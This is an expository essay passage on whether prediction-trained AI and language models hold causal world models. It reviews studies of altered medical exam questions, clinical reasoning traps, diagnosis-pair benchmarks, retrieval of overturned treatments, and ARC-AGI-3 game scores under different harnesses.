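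Later work extends the result to decisions that change the environment, which the original theorem excludes. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers systems that pursue multi-step goals in environments they can fully observe. If such a system has low regret across a sufficiently varied set of goals, its choices can be used to predict what each action leads to, though some causal relations may still be impossible to recover. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to partly observable environments and to systems that choose partly at random.

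The 2025 theorem guarantees a more accurate recovered model when the system can handle longer goals. The bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so it halves when the goals are four times as long. A system that looks only one step ahead need not have learned these probabilities.

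## Language models on altered clinical questions and unfamiliar games

Large language models are experience-based systems too. Their makers train them to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then train them further to give useful answers. Doctors and officials can ask them for advice in plain language. Unlike taxi routes and orbits, this advice can't be checked against an exact rule, so researchers alter familiar questions or set unfamiliar tasks and see whether the models still do well.

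### A language model in 1633

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that systems that predict from past data cannot reason about anything new. People, they say, reason from theories about causes, which lead them to run experiments that produce new data. In their view, a language model can restate and recombine what people have written, but it can generate new knowledge only by chance.

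They illustrate this with a hypothetical language model trained on everything written up to 1633 and asked about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Nearly all the astronomy in its training data would put the Earth at the centre, so it would call Galileo deluded. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer whose claims about the stars and human fates were popular.

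Felin and Holweg compare the model with Galileo. Most scholars of 1633 would have given the same answer as the model, so it would have been no worse than the advisers people could actually have consulted. Training on prediction can also reward more than learning how often a claim appears in the training text, which Felin and Holweg assume determines a model's answers. For example, a model that has learned to add will predict the end of a worked sum better than one that has learned only which numbers are common. Felin and Holweg limit their claim to past and current AI, and accept that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe.

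The Communications of the ACM column *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* makes the same case with simpler tasks. In one, the letters b and u swap places in the alphabet, and the task is to change "q r s t" in the same way that "a u c d" changes to "a u c e". The last letter moves forward one place, so the answer is "q r s b", whereas the usual alphabet would give "q r s u". People find this easy, but the language models in the 2024 study that the column cites often failed.

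The column's example of human foresight is Airbnb, whose founders went ahead although no data suggested that strangers would rent each other's homes. The example leaves out founders who ignored the data and went bankrupt, so it has the same weakness as judging forecasts only on days when a record fell.

### Causes described in text

In Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, says that language models learn from text by people who already have causal models of the world, not from observing the world directly. Language models can pick up some of that causal knowledge without seeing the underlying data. The article adds that their output reflects the writers' causal understanding only weakly.

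This makes them different from the other experience-based systems examined so far. The Pittsburgh pneumonia records made asthma look protective because they contained no asthmatics treated at home. A medical textbook can state that asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous, and a model trained on textbooks can repeat this. Text also reports randomised trials, so it contains the results of interventions, which ordinary hospital records lack. The limits on what a system can learn from observation alone therefore don't apply to language models in the same way. But applying a causal statement to an unusual patient is harder than repeating it.

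According to the same article, Emre Kiciman of Microsoft and fellow researchers found that language models gave correct causal arguments about 97% of the time on basic tasks and 86% on harder ones. Those percentages alone don't separate what the models worked out from what they remembered.

Text can also preserve causal beliefs that later turn out to be wrong. Doctors long treated stable angina, a form of chest pain, by opening the blocked artery with a stent, until the COURAGE and ISCHEMIA trials undermined the practice. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* argues that in the years after COURAGE, a tool searching for evidence would have found more papers for stents than against them. Many clinical AI tools retrieve the articles that most resemble the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. An article can closely resemble the question even if a later trial has contradicted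 it.

Suppose 40 articles support stents, two new trials oppose them, and all 42 resemble the question equally. If the tool retrieves ten, there is a 58% chance that it misses both trials. Felin and Holweg's worry about frequency is well founded in this case, because the number of articles on each side affects which ones the language model receives.

Such reversals are common. According to the essay, about 13% of the articles on medical practice in one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine* overturned an accepted treatment. It also cites a study by Javadi and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted each other. The essay proposes giving more weight to recent papers and stronger study designs. A reader replied with a statement from one product, OpenEvidence, that it already does this, but the statement is the product's own description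 rather than a test result.

The essay doesn't test any product on overturned practices either. Researchers could ask a product for recommendations on a list of such practices, once with the trial that overturned each practice among the supplied documents and once without it. Better retrieval would help if the advice is right only when the model receives the trial, but if the advice is wrong both times, the problem is in the model.

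### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers" (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*). A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, the team gave six models the original and altered versions of these 68 questions and asked the models to reason step by step.

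They argue that a model that reasons about the medicine should do equally well on both forms, because the patient and the right treatment are the same. All six models did worse on the altered form. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each answered between 33 and 42 of the altered questions correctly.

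Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" can make another option defensible. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the correct answer is a fetus. When "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", a knowledgeable person might reasonably choose "an embryo" as close enough, because it is the previous stage. Tam and colleagues excluded questions of this kind. Bedi and colleagues' clinician check, which removed 32 of the 100 questions, serves the same purpose.

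The altered question is harder even when it has a clear answer. Suppose a doctor knows the answer for certain in 60% of questions. In the other 40%, she is unsure, but the right option looks most plausible to her three times out of four, so she scores 90% on the original test. On the altered test, she chooses "none" whenever she knows the missing answer, and picks the most plausible option left when she is unsure. Her score drops to 60%, although her medical knowledge and way of reasoning are the same in both tests.

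*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that language models may answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option that seems least wrong. Apart from GPT-4o and its smaller version, no model tested chose "none of the above" in more than 48.5% of the questions where that was correct.

People also do worse after this change. In an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, which Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell by about a third. Tam and colleagues tested 28 language models on general-knowledge questions. The first three rows of the table come from Bedi and colleagues, and the next two from Tam and colleagues.

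| Test-taker | Original question | "None" is correct | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 66% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Students | 61% | 42% | 32% |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions. Still, if students lose a third of their score, a similar loss in a language model is weak evidence that it only matches patterns. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost much less than the students. Llama's loss is harder to dismiss, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test people on their 68 questions, so nobody knows how much harder the swap made the questions.

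Tam and colleagues checked whether the phrase "none of the above" was itself confusing the models. When the phrase replaced a wrong option, the models scored about as well as on the original questions, so the difficulty arises when the right answer is missing. The drop in score was smaller in mathematics, at 18% for college questions, probably because a solver can calculate the answer before looking at the options.

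They also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions in this format. When "none" was correct, the model's score doubled from 29% to 58%. Its score barely changed on ordinary questions, and it fell from 64% to 55% when "none" was one of the wrong options. Part of the improvement evidently came from choosing "none" more often rather than from understanding the subject better.

Another kind of alteration adds an irrelevant number to a mathematics problem. Suppose a question says that a ward uses 12 masks in the morning and 18 in the afternoon, and asks for the total. The answer is 30, even if the question adds that five of the masks were blue. Someone who answers 25 has subtracted the five only because it appeared in the question. Since the correct answer is unchanged rather than missing, nobody has to decide whether another option is close enough to count as correct.

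### Cues that point to the wrong answer

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions in which a habitual answer is wrong. Exam questions often describe a patient who takes a blood thinner and has a bleed in the brain, so the drug is a familiar cue for bleeding. In the paper's version, the patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. GPT-4o's answer for a patient like this still treated a brain bleed as possible because the recording of brain activity was abnormal. The correct choice was to ask for more of the patient's history.

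Like Professor Glotz's broken leg, the missing brain is a fact that a clinician should notice, so the study needed a human comparison. Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models tested were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each), and o1 (48%). When Kim and colleagues repeated each question 15 times, the models gave wrong answers too consistently, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence.

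The physicians had two hours, or 72 seconds per question, and might have fallen for fewer traps with more time. On the 20 questions that most of them got wrong, they averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%. That comparison is unfair to the physicians, because the researchers chose those questions based on the physicians' mistakes. On the other 80, the physicians averaged 73% and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 52%. The model did about equally well on both sets, so its mistakes seem to have had little to do with what people find hard.

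Kim and colleagues think many of the errors reflect the lack of an internal causal model that would rule out impossible events. That would explain the answer that placed a bleed in a missing brain, and o1's suggestion of measuring a patient's blood pressure on the forehead. But the study measured only answers, and a model could contain the relevant causal knowledge and fail to use it. The researchers also accept that doctors are unlikely to see such questions in practice, so the scores don't measure how often a model would mislead doctors.

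### One diagnosis turned into another

Chen, Zhu and colleagues' *MedEinst* (2026) tests more recent models on 5,383 pairs of artificial patients. The two patients in a pair share most details. In the second, a language model has replaced the findings that distinguish the first patient's disease from its closest rival, so that the rival becomes the correct diagnosis. Four physicians examined 1,500 pairs and judged 96% of them valid.

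GPT-5 diagnosed the original patient correctly in 54 of every 100 pairs. Of those 54, it also diagnosed the altered patient correctly in 16, repeated the original diagnosis in 28, and named a third disease in 10. Among the pairs where each model diagnosed the original patient correctly, GPT-5 repeated that diagnosis in 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. Chen and colleagues focus on this share and regard it as evidence that the models rely on statistical shortcuts and overlook the decisive finding.

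But the researchers had chosen original patients for whom the two diseases were almost equally probable. Someone who guessed between the two each time would get half of the originals right, and in half of those pairs would repeat the old diagnosis for the altered patient. GPT-5's figures of 54% and 52% are close to this, so the repeated diagnoses could come from uncertainty as well as from habit. The guesser would get both patients right in 25 pairs, though, more than GPT-5's 16. The models' accuracy on the altered patients alone would help separate the two explanations. So would physicians' scores on the same patients, but the study compares the models only with one another.

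Chen and colleagues also tested whether an explicit causal structure helps. They built a system around a smaller language model, Qwen3-32B. The system draws a graph linking the patient's findings to the candidate diseases, looks up evidence that would distinguish the diseases, and marks down any disease whose expected signs are missing.

| System | Original right | Both right | Both right, as a share of originals right |
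|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40% | 12% | 29% |
| With the graph | 55% | 20% | 36% |
| With the graph and stored past cases | 69% | 24% | 35% |

Most of the gain was in ordinary diagnosis. When the system diagnosed the original patient correctly, its chance of also diagnosing the altered one correctly rose by only about six percentage points. The stored cases came from the same source as the test and did not improve that chance. Although the researchers call the graph causal, it mainly records which findings support which disease, and a doctor could not use it to predict what a treatment would do.

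### Training that rewards the right answer

These three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* reports that GPT-5 scored 95.84% on the ordinary version of MedQA, which leaves little room for that test to show further progress.

Newer models may depend less on habit. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose scores fell least in Bedi and colleagues' test, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced models' written reasoning with random steps to test whether the reasoning affects the answer. On addition problems, GPT-4 still got 99% right, so its written reasoning had hardly mattered, while DeepSeek-R1 dropped from nearly 100% to 28%. When the team inserted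 a hint that a wrong answer was correct, GPT-4's score fell to 83% and DeepSeek-R1's only to 98%.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning did not have this effect. The difference varies by task, since random steps also ruined GPT-4's multiplication. The experiment examines what causes a model's answer, but a model can still reason consistently from a false belief about medicine.

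*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested 16 newer models on questions about patient records. For some questions, the record was ambiguous or lacked the necessary information, which resembles Kim and colleagues' option to ask for more. All 16 models did worse on both of these kinds of question than on questions whose answer was "yes". Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 0.70, with 0.76 on the "yes" questions and 0.67 on each of the other two kinds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the widest gap, scoring 0.77 on the "yes" questions and 0.33 when the record was ambiguous. The benchmark didn't test altered questions, so it doesn't show whether the newer models would avoid the traps in the earlier tests.

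Rerunning the 2025 tests wouldn't settle that either. Kim and colleagues published their questions, and later models may have trained on them. Tam and colleagues' experiment with Llama also shows that training on a question format can improve a model's answers to new questions in that format. The best protection is to write new questions and keep them private. They should also include ordinary patients for whom the habitual answer is right, because a model that has learned to avoid that answer will get those wrong. With this mixture, as in the balanced X-ray test sets, the familiar cue doesn't predict the right answer.

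### Games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, kept his test tasks private for this reason. In 2019 he introduced ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver has to find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The Communications of the ACM column used ARC as evidence that AI fails at new tasks, saying that people significantly outperformed every algorithm, including OpenAI's o3. That is no longer true of the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it has verified a score of 97.5% for that model.

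The foundation released a harder version, *ARC-AGI-3*, in March 2026. Its interactive environments resemble small video games without instructions. The player has to act, see what changes, and work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

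On the day it announced the 62.7%, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9% for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. A harness determines what information the model receives, how its answers become moves, and what it keeps from earlier in the game. The 62.7% came from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The 99.9% came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text and images available to it when it chooses a move.

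Suppose a model playing a game learns on move 10 that blue doors open only after it touches a red tile, and it meets the next blue door on move 200. If the harness keeps only the last 50 moves, the model has to discover the rule again, whereas a harness that lets it keep notes would let it apply the rule at once. The model would then get very different scores under the two harnesses, though its ability to infer a rule from what it sees is the same.

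Comparisons between models, or between March and September, should therefore use the standard harness. The score with the company's own harness may be more relevant to someone deciding whether to use a complete product, provided the harness's designers didn't build in knowledge of the games. Such help can matter a lot. For example, Liu and colleagues' orbit network represented the force only after people had limited it to two past positions.

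### Experiments a doctor cannot repeat

The September results count against the strong form of Felin and Holweg's claim. They think intervening in the world to produce new data sets people apart from AI. A model that learns the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying moves is intervening in that sense, even if it was trained entirely on past data. The scores do not show how much of the model's performance comes from training on similar games, which would make the environments less new to the model than to a person. Because a game's designers have already decided what counts as winning, the scores also do not test whether a model can decide which problem is worth solving, an ability that Felin and Holweg consider a higher form of intelligence.

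In a game, the player sees the result of a move immediately, and a bad move does little harm. A doctor who sends home an asthmatic patient with pneumonia can't return to that evening and admit the patient instead. She also couldn't learn much from one death, because some patients die in hospital too. Feedback in a game shows the effects of actions, as a randomised trial does in medicine. A model that is excellent at learning from such feedback may still have only confounded records and published studies on which to base medical advice.

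Tests with simulated patients are closer to clinical work because the model has to decide what to ask before it makes a diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that newer models did better at this, but none exceeded 68%, and their failures resembled those of human novices. It suggests that models and novices both learn mostly from written cases that already include all the relevant facts. It also takes the 68% as a sign of a barrier that larger models alone won't overcome. However, the best score at one date is weak evidence of a barrier, since scores on the games rose from 0.50% to 62.7% within six months.

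Simulated patients would still be a limited guide to treatment. A model can experiment on them to learn how each responds to a drug, but the simulated responses will be right only if the simulator's builders knew the drug's real effects. A simulator for economic policy would also have to include what Lucas's sellers do once they come to expect the policy.
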